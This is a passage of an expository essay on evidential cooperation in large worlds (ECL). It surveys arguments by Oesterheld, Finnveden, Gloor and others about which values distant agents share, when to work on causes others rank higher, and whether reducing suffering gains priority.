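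Agents with only private values are harder to accommodate. Someone who cares about nothing but simulations of herself would go from 1,000 units to zero if she gave her galaxy to the shared good. Oesterheld acknowledges that a compromise that shifts resources to shared concerns is bad for such agents. Such a compromise also conflicts with his proposal that every cooperator should expect the same gain. A fair compromise would have to offer these agents something else they want, or they would have no reason to take part. If they stay out, the others can still cooperate, but with fewer resources.

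Some values have many supporters and many opponents. Oesterheld mentions Marxism, Islam and the United States, and doubts that the compromise utility function would favor any of them on balance. He offers this as another reason to disregard idiosyncratic values, but it also means that having many supporters isn't enough for a value to gain weight. If 40% of agents want a monument and another 40% oppose it equally strongly, building it adds nothing to the total. Something that only 10% want and nobody opposes would add more.

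Shared values can protect private ones. Many people, for instance, want other cultures to preserve their heritage. Oesterheld thinks this preference is usually weak and gives way when it conflicts with other preferences. Few people, for example, would want human sacrifices to continue for the sake of tradition.

Agents also don't always gain the most from the good with the widest appeal. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values a benefit to her nation a hundred times as much as a good that everyone values. If a billion of the world's 10 billion people share her nationalism, she does ten times better by cooperating with them than by joining everyone else. She should prefer the universal good only if the people who value it outnumber her fellow nationalists by more than a hundred to one. That condition seems easier to meet under ECL, since few distant agents care about any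 particular nation on Earth. But if her choices correlate mainly with those of other nationalists, the smaller group may still matter more to her.

All of this assumes that agents with different private concerns also want some of the same things for their own sake. People today broadly agree that health, wealth and autonomy are valuable, but Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* warns against inferring that they share the same ultimate values. Those goods help with many different goals, so people may agree on them now and still disagree about what to do with a galaxy. Which values distant agents share is a separate empirical question.

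### Would it change many decisions?

Finnveden accepts the basic argument for favoring shared values, but at first he saw no decisions that it would change. The most obvious decision it might change is how to weigh one's own interests against other people's. But ECL can make people less selfish only if their willingness to sacrifice responds to abstract arguments about how much is at stake. People who think about the far future already believe that their choices could affect enormous numbers of others. Finnveden feels that learning this should have roughly "maxed out" how far such arguments can move him away from selfishness, so ECL should have little further effect.

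Finnveden is describing his own reaction, and someone with strictly linear preferences would react differently. If the size of the future was almost enough reason for her to give up her private projects, a further multiplier could be enough. But Forethought's observation about donors suggests that many people are more like Finnveden. If someone keeps giving a tenth of her income after learning that her donations do a thousand times more good than she thought, she probably won't give more because of ECL.

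He also sees little effect on moral advocacy. ECL might change which values people should promote, but he doesn't think promoting highly specific values to influence the long-term future is a high priority.

His point about selfishness leaves open how people should divide what they already spend on others. Suppose someone gives half her donations to preserving her home town's traditions and half to relieving hunger. Without changing the total, she could have reason to give more of it to hunger relief if many more of the agents she correlates with care about that. Finnveden later noticed a possible example, in which many more aliens share a person's concern about suffering than share her detailed vision of a good future.

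## What can be known about the values of distant agents?

Nobody has observed a distant civilization, so any claim about which values are common in such civilizations rests on indirect evidence. Oesterheld suggests studying humans, particularly those who accept the reasoning behind ECL, as a sample of cooperators everywhere. He also suggests studying the processes that give agents their values, such as evolution, and working out what they would produce on other planets. The two approaches can be combined by starting from a human value and asking whether evolution would favor it elsewhere or whether it is an accident of our history. He warns that it is easy to invent a story that makes any human custom look inevitable.

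We can't affect how distant agents live, so we need to know what they want to happen in places like ours. Oesterheld calls these preferences their far values.

### What people want for distant societies

Hardly anyone has studied how people feel about alien civilizations, so Oesterheld turns to construal level theory. Under this theory, people think about distant things in a similar, abstract way, whether the distance is in time, in space or social. If the theory is right, what people want for their own society's future gives some idea of what they want for societies on other planets. Oesterheld sees some reason to expect other intelligent species to think about distant things in this way too.

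In *Collective futures*, Bain, Hornsey and colleagues (2013) asked 595 people across eight studies to imagine society in 2050 after some change. In the first three studies, society had limited climate change, relaxed its abortion laws or legalized marijuana. In the other five, a religious group had become more powerful. Participants rated how this society would differ from today's in its problems, its economic and technological development, and the character and values of its people. The researchers compared these ratings with participants' present attitudes, such as their willingness to vote for a Muslim politician. Only expected benevolence, meaning how warm and moral people would be, was related to attitudes in every context. Expectations about crime, wealth or competence were related to attitudes in a few contexts at most.

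Oesterheld finds this surprising because he knows of no moral philosophers who explicitly discuss judging outcomes by how virtuous people are. If distant cooperators cared mainly about our benevolence, utilitarians would have to change their priorities considerably, because they count only welfare.

A later study of 6,196 people in 24 countries, which he cites as a similar finding, is less clear-cut. It examined what might motivate people to act on climate change. The prospect of a more caring and moral community motivated people across the countries, but so did the prospect of economic and scientific progress, though the strength of this second motive varied between countries. The 2025 review *Collective future thinking in cultural dynamics* also reports that people in very different countries act to make their future communities more cohesive.

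These results are mostly correlations, and people who already favor legal marijuana may picture a kinder society because they favor legalization. Oesterheld adds that participants may have cared about benevolence only because kind people make each other better off. He also notes that findings in social psychology often fail to replicate, and regards these as illustrative rather than a guide to action.

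He also points out that a devout Jain and a devout Salafist would have very different ideas of a benevolent society. That seems a bigger problem than his brief mention suggests, because two agents who both want us to be moral may disagree about nearly everything we should do.

According to Oesterheld, the psychologists Napier and Luguri found that thinking abstractly weakens people's preferences for loyalty, authority and purity. If distant agents think about us abstractly, they might care more about whether we harm or cheat each other than about whether we obey authority.

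### People who already accept the reasoning

ECL gives us a reason to help only cooperators, and most humans may not be among them. When Hofstadter tried a version of the donation game on twenty friends and colleagues, fourteen defected. But in other experiments, players in a prisoner's dilemma defected 97% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 84% when they knew she had cooperated, and only 63% when they didn't know what she had done. Superrational reasoning could explain the lower rate, since your choice is evidence about hers only while you don't know it, though the standard explanation is that people are irrational. Oesterheld leans toward thinking that people have no strong superrational intuitions in everyday situations, and that those who take ECL seriously therefore don't correlate much with the average person.

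Newcomb's problem is one way to find people who do accept such reasoning. You can take a closed box alone, or take both it and a second box that holds a small sum. A very reliable predictor has put a large prize in the closed box only if she expected you to take that box alone. People who do so, called one-boxers, treat their choice as evidence of what the closed box contains.

Oesterheld looked for views that correlate with one-boxing in a survey of philosophers by Bourget and Chalmers (2014). The largest correlation he reports for one-boxers is with seeing one's own work as Wittgensteinian, at 0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Two-boxers, who take both boxes, were slightly more likely to be atheists (0.125) and to reject communitarianism (0.128). Answers to the trolley problem, about whether to sacrifice one person to save several, were almost uncorrelated with answers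 to Newcomb's problem.

Oesterheld concludes that we can learn little from these results about which values to include in a compromise. They are slightly relevant to the correlation ratio, though. If one-boxing were associated with particular moral views, we would have more reason to suspect that agents correlate mainly with those who share their values, and there is little sign of such an association among philosophers. But agreeing about Newcomb's problem is very different from making correlated decisions about one's career.

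In 2012 and 2013 surveys of LessWrong, an online forum about rational thinking, one-boxers outnumbered two-boxers by about ten to one. In surveys of the forum and overlapping communities, such as effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can), members are overwhelmingly liberal. Many are consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes, and they care more about animals than most people in rich Western countries do.

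Oesterheld regards this as only weak evidence about cooperators elsewhere. Much of the work on non-causal decision theories came out of discussions on LessWrong, so its members' politics and decision theory may be correlated only because of who happened to join. Cooperators elsewhere might instead lean conservative, because people who see themselves as similar to others should find it easier to believe that their decisions correlate, and according to one study he cites, such people may be more likely to be conservative.

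Early adopters of an idea are often atypical. Oesterheld compares them to the computer users of 1970, who needed rare technical skills. Ordinary people soon outnumbered them. If ECL becomes popular in a civilization, most of its cooperators will be people who would never have thought of it themselves, and their values may be closer to the average. He also suggests that some differences would last. For instance, people whose values are unpopular where they live gain more from cooperation in general, so they may be overrepresented among cooperators.

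### What evolution makes likely

On conventional views of physics, nearly all agents either evolved or descend from agents that did. Animals that live in groups face some of the same problems everywhere. Helping relatives spreads an animal's genes, helping partners benefits the animal if they return the favor, and a reputation for helping attracts more partners. Groups whose customs discourage freeloading can also take on larger projects. Oesterheld is reasonably confident that many aliens care about satisfying the preferences of some other agents, such as innocent ones who can reciprocate.

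These pressures explain concern for neighbors much better than concern for strangers in another galaxy, whom no animal could help and who could never return a favor. The members of a species could therefore be extremely cooperative with one another and have no universe-wide values. In humans, concern for distant strangers seems to come partly from extending local concerns by argument and imagination. Evolution gives us some idea of which local concerns other species would have, but little idea of how often they extend them or which ones they extend.

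### Which civilizations spread

Some civilizations may destroy themselves before they can shape their part of the universe, and others may choose not to settle space. Oesterheld thinks the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such a large universe, suggests that one of these outcomes is common. If so, the values of such civilizations should get less weight than they otherwise would.

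The values of the remaining civilizations are harder to determine. Species that fight often and have powerful weapons are more likely to destroy themselves, so the survivors are more likely to be able to cooperate on a large scale. But if the first civilizations to expand take most of the available space, the most influential agents would come from the planets, species and countries that developed technology fastest, and perhaps from a small group within them that controlled the decisive inventions. On Earth, that group might contain between ten and ten thousand people, who would probably be unusually ambitious and competitive. We don't know whether selection for speed is stronger than selection for cooperation.

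Both filters also select for abilities more than for final goals. A civilization has to be well organized to settle a galaxy, but it could be equally well organized whether it wanted to fill that galaxy with art, worship or paperclips. We may therefore be able to rule out many kinds of agents and still know little about what the rest want from us. Such arguments also rely heavily on the history of a single planet.

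The agents who run a civilization may not belong to the species that founded it. Oesterheld discusses emulations, computer programs that reproduce a particular brain in detail. They could copy themselves and think faster than the original species, so they might come to outnumber it. He also expects them to be more willing to accept non-causal decision theories. Many civilizations may also build misaligned AI. If most cooperators are emulations or AI systems, which he considers possible, surveys of living humans sample the wrong population.

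### How people weigh good against bad

In *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, Althaus (2018) proposes measuring a part of people's values that strongly affects their priorities. A person's N-ratio is how much more important she thinks it is to reduce bad things, such as suffering, than to increase good ones, such as happiness. Her E-ratio is how much more good than bad she expects the future to contain.

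Suppose her N-ratio is 100 to 1 and her E-ratio is 1,000 to 1. After she gives the bad its extra weight, the good still outweighs it by ten to one, so she has a strong reason to prevent human extinction. If her E-ratio were only 10 to 1, the bad would outweigh the good by ten to one, and she would do better to work on s-risks or on improving the future in some other way.

Althaus suggests estimating N-ratios by asking people to imagine a new world in which 100 people suffer extremely and *X* people live in a utopia, and to say how large *X* would have to be for them to want to create it. He imagines a few hundred effective altruists answering thirty such questions. If those who demand a large *X* on some questions tend to do so on the others, people may have something like a general N-ratio.

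Althaus considers the average N-ratio of cooperators especially important for ECL. If this ratio is very high, cooperators would probably want us to prioritize reducing s-risks over preventing extinction, while a very low ratio would favor preventing extinction.

He admits that the answers will be hard to interpret. Someone might demand years of happiness for a minute of torture, yet accept a week of depression for a single good hour, so no single ratio would describe how they weigh happiness against suffering. Answers also depend on wording and may change within weeks. He still thinks that people often make better decisions by reasoning from made-up numbers than by guessing at the whole decision.

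Larger and more careful studies can provide better evidence, but only about humans. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2024) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants on questions such as whether people weigh happiness and suffering symmetrically. In *The psychology of population ethics*, which discusses these experiments, one of the researchers writes that the research's main goal was descriptive and that any conclusions about what people ought to do would need a separate project. ECL also requires generalizing from humans to cooperators elsewhere, and Althaus warns against drawing strong conclusions even from surveys of today's cooperators.

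He also conjectures that people agree more about what is bad than about what is good. Very many possible futures would probably seem terrible to at least 99.5% of humans. Far fewer would seem wonderful to that many people, and pessimists may think hardly any would.

Althaus makes a related guess about far values. Many readers react coolly to fictional or speculative societies of happy beings unlike themselves, including the emulations in Robin Hanson's *Age of Em*. If cooperators elsewhere feel the same about us, but care at least somewhat about preventing suffering wherever it occurs, they would rather we avoided terrible futures than created a utopia. The argument bears more directly on how agents feel about alien societies than the studies of future societies do, but it rests on impressions of readers' reactions, and Althaus calls it very speculative.

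### Are we too ignorant to act?

Jim accepts that we have some minor clues about what cooperators in general want. He objects that these are the wrong agents to know about. When Alice, his imaginary s-risk researcher, decides whether to cooperate, what matters is the values of her counterparts, the agents whose decisions correlate with hers. In his view, ECL should change her priorities only if three conditions hold:

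- A substantial number of her counterparts have values different from hers.
- She can find out what those values are and how common each of them is, or at least enough to form useful rules of thumb.
- She knows of actions that would serve the resulting compromise better than pursuing her own goals would.

Jim leaves the first and third conditions open and disputes the second. He thinks Alice should assume that ECL changes nothing for her unless she has a good reason not to. He considers three possible reasons and rejects them all.

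Her counterparts might be a fair sample of all cooperators, in which case the evidence from surveys and evolution would apply to them. Jim doubts that they are a fair sample because he thinks correlated decisions usually come from a common origin, which also shapes values.

Alternatively, only the counterparts who don't share Alice's values might be a fair sample. But an agent with different values can reach the same decision as Alice in only a narrow set of ways, and Jim would be very surprised if all kinds of values were equally likely to lead an agent to decide in one of those ways. Alice would also need to know what proportion of her counterparts have different values, and Jim knows of no reliable way to estimate that.

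Finally, she could try to trace the paths and predict which values each one leads to. Since something as small as a change of mood can alter a decision, this would take extremely detailed simulations, and the resources needed would probably outweigh anything she could gain.

Jim thinks Alice would do worse by acting on a rough guess than by not acting on ECL at all, because there are many more ways to promote something irrelevant than to promote what her counterparts want. She would probably give up progress on s-risks and get nothing in return. He quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who suspects that attempts to act on such ideas with our present understanding will look very misguided in hindsight, even if the decision theory behind them turns out to be right. Jim acknowledges that his own argument relies partly on intuitions.

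### How well does the objection hold up?

Oesterheld had already answered a simpler objection, which many people had raised with him in private, that we should stick to our own values because we are so unsure what other agents value. He replies that we don't know how common our own values are either. On a planet where everyone agreed, people might be justified in giving little weight to any other particular set of values. But people on Earth disagree, so whatever you value, some other values are probably about as common, and you have no special reason to think that yours prevail elsewhere.

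This is a good response to simple ignorance about distant agents' values, but it doesn't address Jim's point. If correlation comes from a common origin, Alice's values are probably more common among her counterparts than among cooperators in general, so she has a special reason to favor them.

A better reply is that the accidents Jim emphasizes have little to do with values. Suppose that a thousand agents think much as Alice does, and that 600 of them care most about preventing suffering while 400 care most about creating happy lives. If mood and chance encounters leave only ten whose decisions match hers, she should still expect about six of the first kind and four of the second. The accidents weaken the correlation without changing the mix of values she should expect. She could get a rough idea of that mix from people around her who reason as she does. Alice would be as ignorant as Jim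 believes only if whatever selects her counterparts favored some values over others in ways she couldn't foresee. If it favored her own values, her problem would instead be a low correlation ratio.

Uncertainty alone also doesn't make an action worthless. Suppose Alice loses 1 unit by her own values if she carries out a project, and she thinks there is a one in ten chance that it is worth 30 units to others and a nine in ten chance that they don't care. If she gives their values half the weight of her own, the expected benefit is 0.1 × 30 × 0.5 = 1.5 units, so she should go ahead, though her effort will probably be wasted. But if others are as likely to oppose the project as to favor it, and equally strongly, the expected benefit is zero. Guesses are therefore least useful on questions where values conflict, and Oesterheld agrees that ECL currently gives no usable advice on abortion, mass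 surveillance or the death penalty.

Jim could object that Alice made up the one-in-ten chance. Since 2023, he has become more skeptical of acting on "seemingly arbitrary" best guesses. But he notes that his earlier self was still keen on other speculative projects that had no better support, so this doubt also counts against much of what Alice might do instead.

Oesterheld argues that some actions require no knowledge of distant agents' values, because they leave the decisions to better-informed successors, and that other actions require very little. For instance, we can be sure that aliens care less than humans do about the Bible or the United States. Some people's far values probably resemble those of many evolved aliens, so we can help those aliens by making these people better able to pursue their goals.

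Oesterheld also proposes moving extreme values toward the middle. Utilitarians care only about welfare, while most cooperators presumably care about many other things too, so it would be good to convince utilitarians to take some of those things into account. He concedes that it isn't clear which things, or how much they should count. This is a serious gap, because a utilitarian who starts caring about something that nobody else values is no more useful to anyone. The rule is also hard to apply when we don't know where the middle is. For example, we don't know how much extra weight the average cooperator gives to suffering, and the human average could be far from it.

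### What could Alice still do?

If Jim is right and Alice can't tell what her counterparts value, she would have no ECL-based reason to promote a particular moral view, or to prioritize reducing suffering on the grounds that aliens would agree. She also couldn't favor a future ruled by humans, aliens or AI systems on the grounds that their values suit distant cooperators. The argument for favoring widely shared values would still be valid, but she wouldn't know which values those are.

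Helping other humans is a less clear case. Alice can ask people what they want, but she would still be guessing that distant counterparts want the same things.

Jim's objection has less force against actions that serve almost any values. Most agents who want anything from the future lose if a war destroys resources they could have used, so Alice needs to know very little about them to see that preventing the war would help them. She could also leave the question of what they value to successors who understand it better, since Jim's objection mainly concerns what humans can find out. Jim doubts, though, that good evidence will ever turn up.

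ECL supports even these actions only if Alice has some counterparts who don't share her values. If DiGiovanni is right that she has almost none, ECL adds nothing to her ordinary reasons for preventing a war, however much she learns about aliens.

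## Should people work on causes that others rank higher?

Suppose Alice does have counterparts with other values and knows roughly what they want. She still has to decide whether to keep reducing s-risks or work on something they rank higher. Lukas Gloor gives a demanding answer in CLR's introduction to the subject, *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*. He describes multiverse-wide cooperation as the idea that people should consider every cause that cooperators favor and choose the one in which they have a comparative advantage, rather than simply work on whatever their own values put first. A person has a comparative advantage in a cause if she gives up less progress elsewhere by working on it than others would.

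Oesterheld's suffering reducer can produce 100 units for others in place of 1 for herself. She needs no special talent for this, because so little suffering remains where she lives that more work on it achieves hardly anything. Elsewhere, an art lover can achieve little more for art, so each can do far more for the other's cause than for her own.

### How large does the advantage have to be?

In an invented example, a million agents care only about reducing suffering, and another million care only about art. Each can produce either 1 unit for her own cause or 3 units for the other. If you are a suffering reducer and you switch causes, the chance that any other suffering reducer switches rises by 1 percentage point (*a*), and the chance that any art lover switches rises by half a point (*b*).

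You should then expect about 10,000 more suffering reducers to switch, so your cause loses 10,000 units. But about 5,000 more art lovers also switch and produce 15,000 units for your cause, a net gain of 5,000. If your influence on art lovers were only a tenth of a point, just 1,000 of them would switch and produce 3,000 units, far less than the 10,000 your cause loses.

In general, if each agent can produce *r* units for the other cause in place of 1 unit for her own, switching pays when

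*r* × *b* > *a*, or *b*/*a* > 1/*r*.

With a threefold advantage, the correlation ratio has to be above one third. At a ratio of 10%, the advantage has to be more than tenfold, and at 1%, more than a hundredfold. For this calculation, you only have to compare the suffering that your own kind would have relieved with the suffering that art lovers relieve instead, not the value of art with the value of relieving suffering.

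Tenfold advantages are probably rare when people choose careers. Gloor points out that people often have a comparative advantage in their own cause, because they feel more strongly about it and know more about what it needs. If Alice has studied s-risks for ten years, she is unlikely to be ten times as useful in a field she has never worked in. Large advantages seem more likely to come from circumstances, such as when someone's own cause has run out of good opportunities or when they happen to know the one person another group needs to meet. They are also much easier to find in small favors, since an hour of an expert's advice can save a beginner weeks.

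Critics of ECL would require a much larger advantage before someone works on a cause that others rank higher. If DiGiovanni is right that agents correlate much more with those who share their values, *b*/*a* may be so small that no realistic advantage is enough. Jim considers whether Alice could at least look for obvious, easy ways to help her counterparts, but doubts that any exist.

### What should upside-focused and downside-focused people do?

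Finnveden looked for groups of humans whose universe-wide values lead them to different priorities in practice. He thinks two groups of longtermists, people who give priority to the far future, stand out. One group has upside-focused values, which, given the facts, recommend mainly bringing about good futures. The other has downside-focused values, which recommend mainly making bad futures less likely, usually by reducing suffering. Which kind a person has therefore depends partly on how much suffering she expects the future to contain.

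Finnveden recommends that people in both groups take high-leverage opportunities to help each other. They should rely somewhat less on their values and somewhat more on comparative advantage when deciding what to work on. They should also avoid actions that would benefit their own values but considerably harm the other group's.

He guesses that we should give the other group's values at least 10% as much weight as our own. At exactly 10%, a downside-focused person should help with an upside-focused project when it benefits the other group's values more than ten times as much as it sets back her own. She should also give up any gain for her own values that causes a loss more than ten times as large for the other group's. A higher weight would lower both thresholds.

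Finnveden suggests dividing the total effort between the two sets of values according to how many people hold each set and are sympathetic to ECL. The split needn't be equal, even if people in each group give the other's values full weight. If one set is less common among ECL sympathizers on Earth than among those in the universe at large, it should get a larger share of the effort here than its share of sympathizers here. For example, if only 20 of 100 ECL sympathizers on Earth are downside-focused, but half of those elsewhere are, downside-focused work on Earth should get more than 20% of the effort.

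Most people could accept two of the three recommendations without believing in ECL. Helping people with other goals when it requires little sacrifice, and not harming them for small gains, are sensible policies for anyone who has to live and work with them. The advice to give one's own values less weight when choosing work depends much more on ECL, because following it can mean giving up progress that nobody on Earth will make up for. Finnveden says the argument has little effect on his overall view because he is sympathetic to both sets of values.

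### Why is it hard to trade case by case?

The two kinds of agent in the invented example had symmetrical opportunities, but distant cooperators will rarely have them. Gloor discusses this problem in CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (2018), which he wrote for internal discussion and calls "half-baked and unpolished." He explores what would follow if ECL worked, but isn't convinced that people should act on it.

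He lists many ways cooperators may differ. Some values are more common than others, easier to benefit, or better known to outsiders. Some people would have to abandon years of work to switch causes, while others have little to lose. Those who hold unpopular values may think about cooperation more often because they are often in conflict with others. Any of these differences could affect whether someone accepts ECL, which would make their decision weaker evidence about people in other positions.

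Even agents who think exactly alike can have trouble cooperating when their situations differ. Oesterheld imagines three players who own different amounts of vanilla and strawberry cake and have different tastes. They could share the cake in infinitely many ways that would leave all three better off, but they can't talk to each other. If you send another player some strawberry cake, you can't tell whether this is evidence that she will send you vanilla, or how much she would send.

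Weak correlation leaves even less room for error. In the example of the suffering reducers and art lovers, with a correlation ratio of 10%, suppose that a suffering reducer can now produce 20 units for art in place of 1 for her own cause, while an art lover can produce only 6 units for suffering reduction in place of 1 for art. A complete swap would be bad for the suffering reducers, since they need more than a tenfold return and would get only a sixfold one. But if art lovers switch completely and suffering reducers switch for 55% of their time, both gain. Both groups gain only when the suffering reducers give between 50% and 60% as much of their time as the art lovers give. Below that range the art lovers lose, and above it the suffering reducers lose. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* derives a formula for when two groups can make a mutually beneficial deal, but the groups would also have to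 arrive at compatible terms without any communication.

Gloor proposes that cooperators choose general rules that people in different situations can all follow, which he calls cooperation heuristics, instead of working out each trade. The simplest is to help others' values when doing so requires little sacrifice, and not to hurt them for small gains. Gloor thinks this rule is hard to get wrong but vague, and that it would capture only a fraction of the possible gains from cooperation.

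A more ambitious rule is to work on priorities you share with people who hold some other values, even if those priorities aren't quite the best by your own values. If supporters of four value systems all want to promote careful moral thinking, they could work on that together. You benefit directly from such work, so you lose less if ECL turns out to be wrong. Gloor tentatively considers this safer than following comparative advantage, which might lead you to do something useless or even harmful by your own values. But he also thinks comparative advantage can produce particularly large gains, and people who share few priorities with others would get little from the safer rule.

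### How can people fool themselves?

Gloor is particularly worried about what he calls superrationalizing, which happens when the rule you think you follow differs from the one that actually guides you. Your choice is evidence that others follow your actual rule, so you may not get the benefits you expect.

He illustrates this with two imaginary value systems. Straightforwardists have priorities that most cooperators share, while Complicatedists care little for the popular causes. A Straightforwardist might decide that a quick look at what most cooperators want is good enough. But this rule appeals to her because it happens to favor her, and people with other values don't share that reason. A Complicatedist can make the same mistake by taking extra care to protect rare values. She may think of this as a general rule of caution, but she adopted it because her own values are rare.

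A Complicatedist can also be too generous. Suppose she works on a popular cause that does nothing for her own values, trusting that whoever is best placed to help Complicatedism will notice and do so. If she never checks whether she is well placed to help some other rare value system, her choice is evidence that others don't check either. Gloor asks why people who benefit from popular causes would work on anything else if even Complicatedists don't.

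He therefore warns against calling a cause "good from a MSR perspective" without asking who will work on it. Popular causes gain weight in the compromise, but if everyone works on them, people whose values are hard to serve may lose from cooperating and have no reason to take part. He and Oesterheld both suggest giving extra weight to the rare opportunities to help such people.

A cooperator could find these opportunities by leaving some choices to chance. She could give herself a small probability of studying the priorities of an unfamiliar value system, in proportion to how common that system is. If it is selected, she will learn things that few others know, and may then have a comparative advantage in advancing its goals. But this only works if she would follow through on an unlikely, inconvenient outcome, because if she would randomize again, she should expect her counterparts to do the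 same.

Gloor hopes that if people sincerely try to be impartial, their remaining biases will be as likely to give any particular value system too much weight as too little. This seems optimistic, since several of his examples involve people making mistakes in their own favor. If cooperators everywhere do that, the mistakes won't cancel out, and everyone will gain less from cooperating.

### Is it better to include more values?

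Gloor argues against including as many value systems as possible, because although each one adds potential partners, cooperators also have to divide their attention among more values. Suppose every value system has equally many supporters. With three value systems, your values get a third of everyone's attention. With three hundred, there are a hundred times as many cooperators, but each gives your values only a hundredth as much attention. Your values get the same total attention, and everyone has to do much more work to find out what the others want.

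According to Gloor, the gains come from shared priorities and comparative advantage, not from the number of participants. Someone with unlimited computing power would do best by including everybody, but he recommends that humans concentrate on values that people on Earth already hold, since we know these best. Our doing so is evidence that people in other civilizations also help the values they know. This doesn't help a value unknown elsewhere, but distant agents could do little for it anyway.

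Gloor also infers that we can't justify acting on ECL simply by the number of agents it would let us influence. Oesterheld replies, in a comment Gloor includes, that a wager like Treutlein's still favors views on which you correlate with more agents who share your values. Those views may also include more agents who don't.

For people who want to try this, Gloor sketches a procedure:

- List the value systems found on Earth and weight them by the number and influence of their supporters who take ECL seriously. Then adjust for accidents of history, perhaps with surveys of moral intuitions.
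- Find out which projects each group considers most valuable, if possible by asking its members. Give lower priority to those that harm other groups, and look for changes that would make the rest more widely useful.
- Work mainly on whatever you can do best compared with other people on Earth who are interested in ECL.
- Set aside some time, such as an hour a month, to think of cheap ways to help a randomly chosen value system.

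Comparing yourself with people on Earth is much easier than comparing yourself with unknown agents elsewhere, and Gloor thinks it is similarly useful. He admits that the procedure relies heavily on intuition and might not produce any gains once we account for everything that could go wrong. He also lists the size of the possible gains as an open question, and without an estimate it is hard to say how often anyone should change careers because of ECL.

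### Should people help others pursue their own goals?

Instead of working on another group's cause, you could make its members better able to pursue it themselves. Oesterheld says people ordinarily have two reasons to increase others' capabilities. They may value doing so for its own sake, like someone who wants the poor to have more freedom. Or they may share the others' goals, like someone who supports democracy because she agrees more with the people than with their dictator. People with less common values, such as those who mainly want to reduce animal suffering, can't be sure that giving others more power will advance their goals.

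ECL gives her a further reason to help people whose goals she doesn't share, as long as cooperators elsewhere share significant parts of those goals. Oesterheld finds some guidance in the capability approach, a branch of economics that measures what people are able to do by factors such as health, education, political participation and property rights. He also cites Evan Williams's dissertation on how to act when we don't know which moral theory is correct. Williams defends democracy and liberty partly because they empower others who may have access to the moral truth.

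Oesterheld doubts that increasing capabilities will often be a top priority. He doesn't explain why, but he mentions some limits. Cooperators should favor people whose values are typical of cooperators elsewhere, which narrows the approach. Some measures also only shift power between groups, without increasing the total effort devoted to cooperators' goals. Another likely problem is that people spend most of what they have on themselves and their families. If someone devotes 1% of her extra income to goals that distant agents share, a donor who makes her $1,000 richer adds only $10 to those goals.

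He makes an exception for good opportunities that take few resources, such as sharing knowledge. A teacher keeps what she knows when she passes it on, so teaching can be worth the effort even if her students use only a little of that knowledge for widely shared goals.

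## Does reducing suffering become a higher priority?

Agents who disagree about almost everything else might agree that suffering is bad. If so, ECL could make reducing suffering more important, even to people who would otherwise have worked on something else. But under ECL, people who care only about suffering should also give weight to other goals, which could lead them to work on it less.

Oesterheld wrote his paper on multiverse-wide cooperation at the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). FRI had a strong interest in whether reducing suffering should become a higher priority. In CLR's *S-risks* (2017), the published version of a conference talk, it declared its commitment to suffering-focused ethics, a family of views that give special importance to preventing suffering. Oesterheld's conclusion supports that priority less than one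 might expect from an FRI researcher. The most direct argument for giving suffering more weight comes from Finnveden, who sympathizes with both upside-focused and downside-focused values.

### Is suffering easier to agree on than a good future?

Finnveden starts from an asymmetry in some people's ethics. For them, a future is bad if it contains suffering, but to be good it has to get many complicated things right, and which things these are depends on accidents of human history. His example is the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written that he would prefer conscious beings not to feel pain, but that the happiness he values highly is more complicated.

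If this is your view, many more aliens may share your concern about suffering than your idea of a good future. You could all gain by putting somewhat more effort into reducing suffering, which you all value, and somewhat less into creating elaborate futures that few others want.

To estimate the gain, Finnveden compares how much influence you have through each kind of work. When you work toward the future you want, your influence is proportional to the number of agents who also want it, weighted by their power, multiplied by their average correlation with you. The same holds for reducing suffering. In his example, ten times as many agents share your conception of suffering as share your conception of a good future, but they are less like you and correlate with you only half as strongly. Reducing suffering then becomes 10 × ½ = 5 times as valuable as it was, relative to creating a good future.

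Suppose 1,000 distant agents share your vision of the future, and your working on it raises the chance that each of them does the same by 1 percentage point. You should then expect 10 more of them to work on it. If 10,000 agents share your concern about suffering, and your working on suffering raises their chance of doing the same by half a point on average, your choice is evidence that 50 more of them work on it.

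The gain disappears if the average correlation is a tenth as strong instead of half, because you should then expect only 10 more agents to work on suffering. The number probably can't be lower than that, because the 1,000 agents who share your vision presumably also care about suffering, so they are among the 10,000 and already account for those 10. The average would be a tenth as strong only if the other 9,000 didn't correlate with you at all.

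In general, the value of reducing suffering rises by a factor of

1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*,

where *n* is how many times as many agents share your concern about suffering as share your vision, and *r* is how strongly the additional agents correlate with you compared with those who share both. Finnveden's figures correspond to an *r* of about 0.44. The table shows the factor for some other values.

| | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = ⅓ | *r* = 1 |
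|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n* = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *n* = 2 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2 |
| *n* = 10 | 1 | 1.9 | 4 | 10 |
| *n* = 100 | 1 | 10.9 | 34 | 100 |

If DiGiovanni is right that agents correlate mainly with those who share their values, *r* is low and the factor is close to 1 unless *n* is very large. But the additional agents share one of your values, so they may correlate with you more than agents who share none.

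The top row of the table applies to people whose idea of a good future is simple, such as a universe full of pleasure. Animals on other planets probably need rewards as well as warnings, so aliens who come to care about strangers' pain may also come to care about strangers' pleasure. If as many agents value happiness as object to suffering, *n* is 1 and the asymmetry gives these people no reason to favor either goal.

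Finnveden gives a one-third chance to ending up with fairly simple values. Suppose someone is equally unsure, and apply the numbers from his example. If her values turn out to be simple, 50 more agents work on whichever cause she chooses. If they turn out to be complex, 50 more work on reducing suffering but only 10 more on her vision of the future. The averages are 50 and about 23, so reducing suffering becomes about 2.1 times as valuable, instead of the five times it would be if she were sure her values were complex.

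Althaus's conjecture that people agree more about terrible futures than about wonderful ones would support a higher *n*, but the conjecture is about humans. Finnveden says the whole argument is "possibly" an implication of ECL and that he has thought about it less than anything else on his list. The fivefold figure only illustrates how the argument works.

### Which futures does nearly everyone want to avoid?

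Oesterheld makes a related argument about AI safety. FRI had earlier looked for ways to make failures in AI development less harmful. Developers would try to rule out the worst outcomes without having to control in detail what future an AI system creates. Oesterheld regards this as cooperative because people disagree about what that future should be. Some want to fill the universe with concentrated pleasure, while others imagine many human civilizations without poverty or disease. But nearly everyone, he writes, sees premature death, suffering, war and extinction as bad. If ten equally common value systems each want a different future, preventing an outcome they all dread serves ten times as many agents as promoting one of those futures.

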